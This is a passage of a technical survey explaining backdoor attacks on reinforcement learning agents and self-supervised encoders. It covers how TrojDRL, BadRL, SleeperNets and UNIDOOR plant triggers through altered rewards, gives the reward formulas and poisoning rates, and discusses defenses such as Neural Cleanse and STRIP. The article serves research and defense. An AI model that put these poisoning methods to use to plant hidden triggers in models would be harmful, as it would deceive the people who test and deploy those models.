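# Backdoor attacks and defenses in reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning

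## What is a backdoor when there are no labels?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model does its intended task about as well as a clean model, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers developed the idea from 2017 onward on image classifiers, which learn from pictures labelled by people. Reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning don't use such labels. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from raw data, such as unlabelled photographs. Both are open to backdoors, even though the best-known classifier attack works by falsifying labels, which neither method uses.

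### The classifier case

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sets out the standard recipe. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps a small patch on copies of them, gives the copies a false label and adds them to the training set. A network that fits this mixture has to learn both the ordinary task and an extra rule, which is to output the attacker's label when the patch is present. The user usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the patch and override the first. *BadNets* showed that one ordinary network can learn both the task and the rule. In tests on a handwritten-digit classifier, covering all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the network failed to output the false label on at most 0.09% of stamped images.

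They then used photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the patch. The backdoored network classified 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It also classified a real stop sign near their office as a speed-limit sign when they stuck a Post-it on it.

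Four measures recur in this literature, and we can define them using a digit classifier from *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Gao and colleagues stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training digits and relabelled all 600 as "7".

- The trigger is the square.
- The poisoning rate is the share of training data that the attacker alters, here 600 / 50,000 = 1.2%.
- The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker chose when the trigger is present. Here it was 99.86%.
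- Benign performance is how well the model does its intended task without the trigger. Here it was 98.86% accuracy on clean digits, about the same as an honest model.

An attack success rate means little without the model's accuracy on benign inputs, since a model that labels every digit a 7 scores 100% on an attack that targets 7. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that the most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%.

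Even here, the attacker does not strictly need false labels. In what Abad and colleagues call a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but keeps their true labels, typically by stamping the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. The network can still learn the trigger as a sign of that class. This variant most closely resembles the attacks on unlabelled data.

### Reward in place of labels

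*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) explains reinforcement learning through the example of a car that learns to drive. At each time step, the learning program, or agent, observes a state, which here consists of the car's position, the other cars and the colour of the traffic lights. It then chooses an action, such as braking or turning left. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is positive if the car got closer to its destination and negative if it hit something. The policy, written $\pi$, is the function the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes.

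Running a red light also brings the car closer to its destination, at least for a second. So training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its face value. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

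$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V_\pi(s')\,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state: the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. The Q-function is the same quantity for a state together with a particular first action.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides training methods into those that fit value estimates and those that adjust the policy directly. The two algorithms that backdoor papers attack most often are DQN (deep Q-network), which is of the first kind, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is of the second. DQN stores past experience, trains a network on it to estimate the Q-function, and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO gathers fresh experience with the current policy and shifts the policy, in small steps, toward actions that did better than expected.

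For a policy, the natural counterpart of the false label is a target action. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write $\delta(s)$ for the state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ for the target action and $\pi^+$ for the backdoored policy. The attacker wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^+(\delta(s), a^+)\right],$$

the average probability of the target action when the trigger is in view, and to minimise

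$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|\,\right],$$

the average gap in value between the backdoored policy and an honestly trained one in the untouched environment. If the target action is "brake", attack success is how often the car brakes on seeing the trigger, and benign performance is the return it earns on roads without one. The poisoning rate becomes a share of time steps.

The car learns whether braking was right from the return that follows, because the training data has no label for it, so an attacker has to change the link between action and return. Doing this without side effects is harder than relabelling a picture, because time steps are not independent of each other. Suppose the car reaches its destination in three steps with rewards of −1, −1 and +10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The return from the first step is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. An attacker who adds 5 to the last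 reward alone raises that return to 10.25, although the first two steps look unchanged. This may alter how the car drives on ordinary roads.

Later rewards can also outweigh the attacker's reward, a problem that doesn't arise with false labels in a classifier. Suppose the attacker gives a reward of +1 for braking in front of the trigger and −1 for any other action. These are the fixed values used in TrojDRL, an early attack on game-playing agents. If braking leads to states worth 5 and driving on leads to states worth 10, then with a discount factor of 0.9, braking totals 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and driving on totals −1 + 9 = 8. The agent will learn to drive on whether or not the trigger is present.

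### Related inputs in place of labels

Self-supervised learning produces an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its embedding. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a well-funded organisation trains the encoder on a huge unlabelled dataset. Other people then train a small downstream classifier on top of it, using a modest number of labels for their own task.

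Contrastive learning is the kind of self-supervised training that most of the attacks target. SimCLR, a popular version, takes each image and makes two random variations of it by cropping, blurring and so on. These are its augmented views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. Training pulls the embeddings of positive pairs together and pushes those of negative pairs apart, by minimising the InfoNCE loss. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

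$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^{\top} f(x^+)/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(f(x)^{\top} f(x^+)/\tau\right) + \sum_{x^-} \exp\left(f(x)^{\top} f(x^-)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $x^+$ are the positive pair, and the sum runs over the negatives $x^-$. The product $f(x)^{\top} f(x^+)$ measures how similar two embeddings are, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The formula has no term for what the picture shows. With a single negative and $\tau = 0.5$, similarities of 0.9 for the positive pair and 0.1 for the negative give a loss of about 0.18. If the two similarities were equal, the loss would be about 0.69.

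OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, applies the same idea to images and text, with a separate encoder for each. In a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N(N-1)$ mismatched ones. CLIP can then classify images without labelled examples. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and CLIP picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

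In this kind of training, the choice of which inputs count as related takes the place of labels. An attacker who wants a model to associate a trigger with dogs can add the trigger to photographs of dogs and release them. Both views of such a photograph tend to contain the trigger and parts of a dog, so training the model to give the views similar embeddings also links the trigger to dogs. Random cropping can cut a small patch out of one view, so some attackers prefer triggers that survive augmentation, such as a slight change to the image's frequency spectrum. Image-text training gives the attacker more control, because whoever contributes a pair also writes the caption, and a false caption has much the same effect as a false label.

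Training without labels also changes how the model handles poisoned images. Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive attacks, poisoning 1% of the data in each. In the supervised runs, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the poisoned images formed their own cluster in the network's internal representation. Several classifier defenses rely on detecting this separation. In the contrastive runs, the two losses fell at a similar pace and the poisoned images overlapped with real members of the target class. But on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the contrastive attack succeeded only 42% to 48% of the time, depending on the training method, compared with 84% to 98% for the supervised attacks.

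An encoder also has no classes, which makes the attack harder. Suppose the backdoor makes the encoder place images with the trigger near images of dogs. If the downstream user classifies traffic signs, the classifier will output whichever sign covers that region. The attack's success therefore depends on both the encoder and the downstream classifier, and the attacker may have to guess what the classifier will be used for. In BadEncoder, where the attacker modifies the encoder directly, the attacker picks likely tasks in advance and collects a few example images of each target class.

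### Who can plant a backdoor

Abad and colleagues list three ways to plant a backdoor in a model: through its training data, its training code or its weights. Which of these an attacker can use depends on how the victim obtains the model. Reinforcement learning also has a supplier that image classification lacks, the maker of the simulator.

| Attacker | What they can alter in reinforcement learning | What they can alter in self-supervised learning |
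|---|---|---|
| Contributor of data | Recorded experience, if the agent trains on recordings | Unlabelled images, or images with their captions |
| Intruder on the training machine | Observations, rewards and sometimes actions | The data, the augmentations, the training code |
| Supplier of a simulator | What the agent observes, how the world responds, what it rewards | No direct counterpart |
| Supplier of a finished model | The policy's weights | The encoder's weights |

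The contributor is the weakest of the four attackers and probably the hardest to exclude. Li and colleagues assume a contributor who knows neither the model nor the training method and has only a few images from the target class. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, an intruder on the server who can read each finished episode before choosing which steps to change.

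A supplier of a finished model can change the weights in any way, including setting them by hand, but cannot control what happens after delivery. Jia and colleagues point out that the supplier could be a third party who downloads a clean encoder, modifies it and publishes it again. Retraining by the customer helps only partly. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. For a network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

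### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish it from a backdoor because the alteration is specific to one image and the attacker doesn't have to modify the model. The first distinction fails for universal adversarial perturbations, which Gu and colleagues already cite. These are single patterns that fool a clean model on many different images, and from the outside they look a lot like triggers. The second distinction holds, so the defining feature of a backdoor is that someone tampered with the training or the weights.

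Poisoning can also just make a model worse. Gu and colleagues mention an attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. Anyone who tests such a model on held-out data will notice the errors. If an attacker scrambles the rewards used to train a self-driving car, the car will drive badly in its first trial. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) classes backdoors as attacks on a system's integrity rather than its availability. A backdoored model stays usable, and people go on using it. Some backdoors are designed to cause random errors instead of one chosen output, but only when the trigger is present.

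### Defenses built for classifiers

Researchers working on policies and encoders repeatedly adapt three families of classifier defense or show that they fail. The published results for these defenses deserve some caution. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defenses they reviewed were tested on the small benchmarks MNIST or CIFAR-10, while the much harder ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs, appeared in only about 20% of the papers. Researchers considered an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense, for only about 58% of the defenses. When Abad and colleagues reran some of the defenses on ImageNet-1K, only one removed the backdoors and left a usable classifier.

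Neural Cleanse is the standard example of trigger inversion, the search for an input change that would activate a suspected backdoor. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to nearly any image. A backdoor is a shortcut, so its target label should need a much smaller patch than the others, and the method flags labels that fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues detected all six of their backdoored models and none of the clean versions, though in one face recogniser with 1,283 labels they also wrongly flagged 23 labels. *Pick your Poison* (2023) documents a worse failure on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the search found a highly effective "trigger" for any class, backdoored or not, and the one for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The method also needs a list of outputs to go through, which a policy with a handful of actions has but a bare encoder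 lacks.

STRIP filters inputs while the model is running. It blends each incoming image with several others and rejects the input if the model's predictions for the blends vary too little, as measured by their entropy. For example, a clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0 gets varied predictions, whereas an 8 with the trigger on it is classified as a 7 every time. In tests by Gao and colleagues, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, the filter let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. The method relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the image, so a trigger whose effect depends on the rest of the image is harder to detect.

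Fine-tuning and pruning try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-tuning briefly continues training on clean data. Pruning deletes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, which are assumed to hold the backdoor. Liu and colleagues showed why neither is enough alone. Clean data never activates the dormant neurons, so fine-tuning leaves their weights unchanged, and an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that the model also uses for clean inputs. Pruning and then fine-tuning cut attack success on a speech recogniser from 77% to 2%, while fine-tuning alone cut it only to 44%. On traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the attack still succeeded 29% of the time after both steps. Fine-tuning alone also falls short on text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that a sentiment classifier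 with a backdoor triggered by sentence structure scored 92% on clean sentences after plain fine-tuning, but the trigger still flipped its answer about 42% of the time.

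## How can altered rewards plant a trigger in a policy?

Most backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning work by changing rewards. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the states the agent observes and alters the rewards around them, so the agent trains in a modified version of its environment. Rathbun and colleagues call the original environment $M$ and the modified one $M'$. The attacker has to choose $M'$ so that the trained agent has a high probability of taking the target action $a^+$ in any triggered state $\delta(s)$, while its value in normal states stays unchanged. That value is measured in $M$ because the owner will test the agent there. These two aims conflict, since a reward large enough to teach the target action can also change what the agent learns about everything else.

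### Paying for the target action

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, were the first to plant backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents during training. Their victims played Atari video games, and the trigger was a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in the top left corner of the screen. The attack goes like this:

1. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps the patch on the state before the agent sees it.
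2. The agent chooses an action based on the stamped state.
3. The attacker replaces the reward with +1 if the agent chose the target action and −1 if it chose anything else.
4. The agent updates its policy in the usual way, with the false reward in its data.

With a general constant $c$ in place of 1, the rule is

$$R(\delta(s), a) = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if } a = a^+ \\ -c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

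Penalizing other actions matters as much as rewarding the target action. These agents use an actor-critic algorithm, which estimates the value of each state and reinforces an action according to its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, or how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. Suppose the agent currently takes the target action half the time, ignoring later rewards. If the attacker gives +1 for every action in a stamped state, the state's value is 1, every action has an advantage of 0, and the agent learns no preference. If the attacker gives +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, the state's value is 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others have −1.

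Kiourti and colleagues tested this with two levels of attacker access. A weak attacker controls only what the environment sends back, so it has to wait for the agent to try the target action. A strong attacker, such as a company that trains agents for customers, can also override the agent's actions. It forces the target action in half of the stamped states and some other action in the rest, so the agent receives each reward often.

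Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to plant the backdoor. Across six games, the backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the strong attacker's agent lost a life after the patch had been on screen for an average of 24 consecutive states, and the weak attacker's after 26, while a clean agent shown the same patch lasted 723. About 20 states pass between two hits of the ball, so the backdoored agents typically missed it one of the next times it came down. Without the patch, the strong attacker's agent lasted 660 states and the weak attacker's 621, compared with 613 for the clean agent. In this game at least, the strong attacker's power to override actions made almost no difference.

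### Choosing the most harmful moments

TrojDRL stamps states at regular intervals, whether or not the target action would do any damage there. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, ask first how much the agent stands to lose. They define the attack value of a state as

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^+),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the honest environment and $Q^*$ is its Q-function. This is the return the agent gives up by taking the target action once and playing perfectly afterwards. For a car whose target action is "brake", it might be 0.5 on an empty road and 8 with a lorry close behind. The attacker keeps a list of the attack values seen so far and poisons a state only if it ranks near the top. When the agent is in use, the attacker again shows the trigger only at such moments, whereas TrojDRL's attacker leaves it in view until the agent fails.

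BadRL also fits the trigger to each state. It searches for a trigger pattern that makes the policy's gradient on the triggered state resemble its gradient on the clean one, so that ordinary training reinforces the backdoor instead of slowly erasing it. Using both techniques, Cui and colleagues poisoned 0.003% of training steps, about an eighth of the share poisoned by TrojDRL. On Breakout, they report three times TrojDRL's attack success while showing the trigger half as often.

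The attack poisons less data but requires more access. The attacker has to estimate $Q^*$, so Cui and colleagues assume the attacker can run a simulator of the clean environment for as long as necessary. They suggest that someone attacking self-driving cars could collect data by driving in the same area. Rathbun and colleagues think such access is unlikely when the victim trains in a proprietary environment, and they add that fitting the trigger requires the gradients of the victim's policy network. Cui and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the training algorithm, but that label seems generous given how much access the attack requires.

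### Why fixed rewards can fail

TrojDRL and BadRL both use a fixed reward of $\pm c$, and neither comes with a proof that this works beyond the games tested. Rathbun and colleagues constructed two small environments in which a fixed reward cannot work.

In one of them, the target action at the start brings $+c$ and nothing afterwards. The alternative, $a_1$, brings $-c$ but leads to a state called Survive, where the agent can take the target action repeatedly and collect $+c$ each time if the trigger stays in view. At a discount factor of 0.9, collecting $c$ forever is worth $c/(1-0.9) = 10c$, so $a_1$ is worth $-c + 0.9 \times 10c = 8c$, while the target action is worth only $c$. The agent will therefore refuse the target action at the start, because it has learned to expect more reward for it later. Raising $c$ doesn't help, because both values grow in proportion to $c$. Rathbun and colleagues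 state that the attack fails whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. Their calculation leaves the first reward in Survive undiscounted, and with the Bellman equation's usual discounting the threshold is 2/3, but training runs commonly use discount factors well above either.

The other environment shows damage to normal behaviour. Two routes lead to the finish, one passing through a single state on the way and the other through two. The attacker adds the trigger to each of these states with probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate, and an agent that has learned the backdoor earns $+c$ each time. If the finish also pays $c$, the values from the start are

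$$\text{slow: } \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c \qquad\qquad \text{fast: } \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c,$$

and the slow route is better whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $c = 1$. The slow route is worth 1.07 and the fast one 0.99. With no poisoning the figures would be 0.73 and 0.81, so the attack has taught the agent to dawdle, and it will dawdle in tests where no trigger ever appears.

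These attacks use poisoning rates far below 20%, and at 0.5% the condition would require a discount factor above 0.995. But the attacker's constant need not equal the reward at the finish. If that reward is $F$, the slow route has the higher return when $\beta c > (1-\gamma)F$, so a large $c$ can have the same effect at a low poisoning rate. In the earlier car example, where braking led to states worth 5 and driving on led to states worth 10, $c$ had to exceed 2.25 for braking to have the higher return. A larger $c$ would make braking the better choice, but it would also make detours through triggered states more attractive. In some environments, no single value of $c$ makes the agent choose the target action without also encouraging detours.

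### A reward that cancels the future

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues built in response, changes the false reward from state to state. By the Bellman equation, an action in a triggered state is worth $r + \gamma V(s')$. The attacker wants this total to be 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, whatever comes next. So the attacker subtracts the future in advance:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

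where $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the next state is worth 10, so the discounted future is worth 9. The target action then earns $1 - 9 = -8$ and any other action earns $0 - 9 = -9$. When the agent adds the 9 back in, the totals are 1 and 0. The totals are the same even if the two actions lead to different states. In the braking example, braking earns $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$ and driving on earns $0 - 9 = -9$, and adding back the futures of 4.5 and 9 again gives 1 and 0. With fixed rewards of $\pm 1$, the totals were 5.5 and 8, so the agent drove on.

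This leaves a problem one step earlier. A triggered state is now worth at most 1 to the agent, even if the same state without the trigger is worth 10, so whatever action led there looks worse than it should. The attacker therefore also corrects the reward for the step into the triggered state. Let $s_p$ be the triggered state and $s_c$ its clean version. If the true reward for that step was $R$, the agent instead receives

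$$R - \gamma V(s_p) + \gamma V(s_c).$$

Suppose the true reward was 2 and the agent has fully learned the backdoor, so that $V(s_p) = 1$. The corrected reward is $2 - 0.9 + 9 = 10.1$. The agent adds the discounted value of the triggered state, 0.9, and gets 11, the same as it would have without any attack ($2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$).

Two theorems follow from these rewards:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states of $M'$ if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1.
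- A policy is optimal in the normal states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in the honest environment $M$.

The claim about triggered states holds because, once the future-value terms cancel, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there, which is at most 1. For normal states, Rathbun and colleagues show that every policy has the same value in $M'$ as in $M$. With the corrections in place, the gap between the two values at any state equals $\gamma$ times the average gap at the states that follow. The largest gap is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, it must be zero.

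The theorems assume that triggered states never occur naturally in the clean environment, because the false rewards would then contradict the true ones. They also assume that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one clean state, that the attacker knows the current policy's exact value in every state, and that the training algorithm finds an optimal policy. In practice, Rathbun and colleagues estimate the values and accept triggers that occur naturally but rarely. But a real agent uses one neural network for both normal and triggered states, and its training ends after a finite number of steps. The theorems show that the attacker's two aims are compatible, but not how much poisoning a particular agent needs.

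The false rewards can also differ greatly from normal ones. In the examples above, an environment that gave a reward of 2 for a step produced rewards of −9 and 10.1, and in other environments the distortion has no upper limit. Rathbun and colleagues call this the main limitation of their attack, since an owner could scan for outliers. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can erase the changes. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points this out and introduces Q-Incept, an attack designed for bounded rewards.

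### Inner-loop and outer-loop access

To subtract the value of the next state, the attacker has to know that value, which is still unknown when the agent acts. In TrojDRL and BadRL, the attacker has what Rathbun and colleagues call inner-loop access. The attacker sits between the agent and the environment, sees each state as it arrives and must immediately decide whether to add the trigger. After the agent acts, the attacker changes the reward, still without knowing how the episode will turn out.

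SleeperNets uses outer-loop access. The attacker lets the agent finish an episode undisturbed, reads the whole record, and rewrites randomly selected steps before the training algorithm learns from them. The discounted sum of the rewards recorded after each step serves as an estimate of the state's value, similar to the estimates made by training algorithms such as PPO. Because these estimates are noisy, SleeperNets has a parameter, $\alpha$, that sets how much of the estimated future value to subtract from the reward. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker subtracts all of it, and at $\alpha = 0$ the reward in a triggered state goes back to a fixed $\pm c$.

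Rathbun and colleagues argue that outer-loop access requires nothing extra, because an intruder who can intercept states and rewards on the training machine can usually read the stored episodes too. That seems right for an intruder on the machine, but it is less convincing for TrojDRL's weak attacker, who supplies a tampered environment and never touches the learner's memory. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), whose attack does not change the rewards, treats SleeperNets as the state of the art among attacks that adapt the reward, but describes the access that SleeperNets and competing attacks need as less realistic.

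### The comparison in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on PPO agents in six environments: two Atari games, a racing game, a motorway simulator, a robot car that must avoid obstacles to reach a goal, and a Bitcoin trading simulator. Each result averages three training runs with different random seeds. To measure attack success, they recorded a normal episode, added the trigger to every observation in it, and computed how often the agent would choose the target action. The table gives this rate, followed by the agent's return on the normal task as a percentage of a clean agent's, capped at 100.

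| Environment | Poisoning budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
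| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

In the Atari rows, TrojDRL-W does nearly as well as SleeperNets, which is why the weakness of fixed rewards went unnoticed for several years. On Highway Merge, the agent has to move left to make room for a car joining the road, and the target action is to merge right, which can cause a collision. BadRL-M fails there because it poisons only states with a high attack value, which are so rare in this environment that it poisons almost nothing.

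TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M are weakened variants of the published attacks. TrojDRL-W can't override the agent's actions, and BadRL-M uses the same hand-made trigger as the other two attacks instead of one fitted to each state. Rathbun and colleagues wanted to compare ways of setting the reward under equal access. They also consider overridden actions easier to detect and note that SleeperNets could use a fitted trigger too. These are reasonable grounds, but the table gives little evidence of how the original BadRL would have performed. Rathbun and colleagues picked values of $c$ at the edge of what the two older attacks could tolerate, which favours those attacks. However, they reported each attack's best setting, out of two for the older attacks and generally six for SleeperNets, which favours SleeperNets.

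The most quoted figure, 100% success on Highway Merge, also doesn't test the central idea, because it appears to come from runs at $\alpha = 0$, where the attacker doesn't subtract future return in triggered states. The attack still had outer-loop access and the reward correction one step earlier, which were evidently enough when $c$ was 40. At the same $\alpha$, SleeperNets reached 95% success on Highway Merge with a poisoning budget of 0.25%, while TrojDRL-W needed ten times that budget to pass 90% and lost 11% of its normal return.

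Car Racing gives better evidence for the subtraction. At the larger of the two constants, SleeperNets succeeded 22% of the time with $\alpha = 0$, 74% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100% with $\alpha = 1$. On Highway Merge with $c$ cut to 10, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased success from 84% to 99%. At $c = 5$, however, full subtraction reached only 34%, and results varied widely across seeds. The attack therefore still needs some tuning, despite its theoretical guarantees in the limit.

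The attacker also has to poison enough steps for the trigger to work without hurting the policy's normal performance too much. On Highway Merge, poisoning 0.1% of steps gave 1% success, while poisoning 5% gave almost full success but cut the normal return to 77%. In easier environments, the attacker can poison much less by stopping whenever success reaches 100% and resuming if it drops. This reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading.

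### Adjusting the reward and the trigger during training

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran TrojDRL with a range of fixed rewards on 38 backdoor tasks in six standard control problems, and found that no single value worked on all of them. They also say that SleeperNets needs expert tuning for each task. Their own attack trains one network on the normal task and the backdoor together, and adjusts the reward based on the network's progress on both.

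UNIDOOR uses the agent's stored experience to keep one smoothed score for the normal task and another for the backdoor. It starts poisoning only once the agent performs the normal task well enough. A backdoor is usually much simpler than the normal task, so if poisoning starts too early, the backdoor dominates training and the agent may never learn the normal task. Ma and colleagues found that a higher false reward tends to improve attack success and hurt normal performance, so the attacker uses the two scores to decide whether to raise or lower it. The attacker adjusts the reward sparingly, because reinforcement learning is unstable and a bad adjustment can be hard to undo. Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs and three training algorithms, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks.

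Ma and colleagues disagree with Rathbun and colleagues about whether the attacker needs to override the agent's actions. Rathbun and colleagues call it unnecessary, and all six of their environments offer the agent a short list of discrete actions. A robot arm chooses from a continuous range of forces, so it will almost never hit on the exact target action by chance, and the attacker will almost never get to reward that action. Ma and colleagues therefore rewrite some of the recorded actions, which they consider crucial for continuous control. Both positions seem right for the environments each group studied.

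The trigger itself leaves room for improvement too. Many control agents observe a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and attackers have usually made a trigger by setting an arbitrary one to an arbitrary value. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, optimise three choices:

- **When to start.** The attacker waits until a statistical test finds no significant difference between the agent's recent scores and the ones before them. Without a waiting period, an agent learning to control Hopper, a one-legged robot, stayed near zero on its normal task throughout training.
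- **Which number to change.** The attacker computes Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, to find the number that most influences the policy's output.
- **What to set it to.** The attacker follows the policy's gradient toward the value that most favours the target action, within the limits the environment allows.

Li and colleagues report higher attack success than five earlier methods across nine tasks and three training algorithms. Their success rates include 99.9% on Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and 98.3% on Hopper with PPO. But their trigger exploits sensitivities that the agent would have anyway, so some of its effect may be closer to that of an adversarial example than to that of a planted rule.

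SpecDRL, the attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), hides the trigger in the parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive, which makes the trigger harder to notice. It uses its poisoning budget on the most influential steps of each finished episode, judged by the return still to come and the error in the agent's value estimate. It also limits how far the false rewards can shift the overall return, to address the outlier problem in SleeperNets. The attack reached nearly 100% success on 12 Atari games while keeping normal performance. TrojDRL's fixed ±1 rewards already get close to 100% on Atari, so the concealment is the more interesting claim, and tests outside Atari would be more informative about the reward scheme.

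### Training methods that change the risk

These experiments mostly used plain training code. In practice, developers often add plasticity interventions, which help a network stay able to learn. A network gradually loses this ability when it trains for a long time on shifting data, and a reinforcement learning agent's data shift whenever its policy does. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on UNIDOOR, examined how these interventions affect backdoors. They ran 14,664 cases that combined seven interventions, and five mixtures of them, with four attacks: TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR.

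The interventions had small effects when the attacker poisoned an agent that was learning from scratch. The effects were larger when the attacker downloaded a trained agent, trained the backdoor into it and republished it, and most interventions then weakened the attack. Weight clipping, which caps the size of the network's weights, reduced attack success by an average of 17%, apparently because a backdoor depends on a few unusually large weights. It's a poor trade-off as a defense, because the same agents' performance on their normal tasks fell by 20%.

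Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was the exception. Before each update, it looks for the small change to the weights that would increase the loss most, then computes the gradient at the changed weights. This steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. On finished robot-control agents, SAM raised average attack success from 0.178 to 0.326 and normal performance from 0.745 to 0.814. Ma and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to sharp spikes in the loss, which a few triggered steps with large false rewards create. In their account, SAM amplifies the gradients from these spikes, so the network learns the backdoor quickly and settles at weights where later updates don't remove it. One mixture that included SAM raised attack success to 0.418 and normal performance to 0.915.

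The starting figure of 0.178, an average over four attacks, is far below the 100% that SleeperNets reached in all six of its environments. Without SAM, the four attacks mostly failed to retrain a finished robot controller, although their inventors describe two of them as universal. Planting a backdoor in an agent that has already learned its task seems to be much harder than planting one while it learns.

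Ma and colleagues also suggest using sharpness to detect backdoors. During training, the range of sharpness was more than seven times as wide in attacked agents as in clean ones, so a developer could watch for sudden spikes. They caution that normal levels differ a lot between tasks and that spikes may have causes other than an attack. SAM also removed nearly all of the extra sharpness, so spikes would be hardest to detect in the agents that take a backdoor most easily.

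## Can the attack work when rewards are bounded or out of reach?

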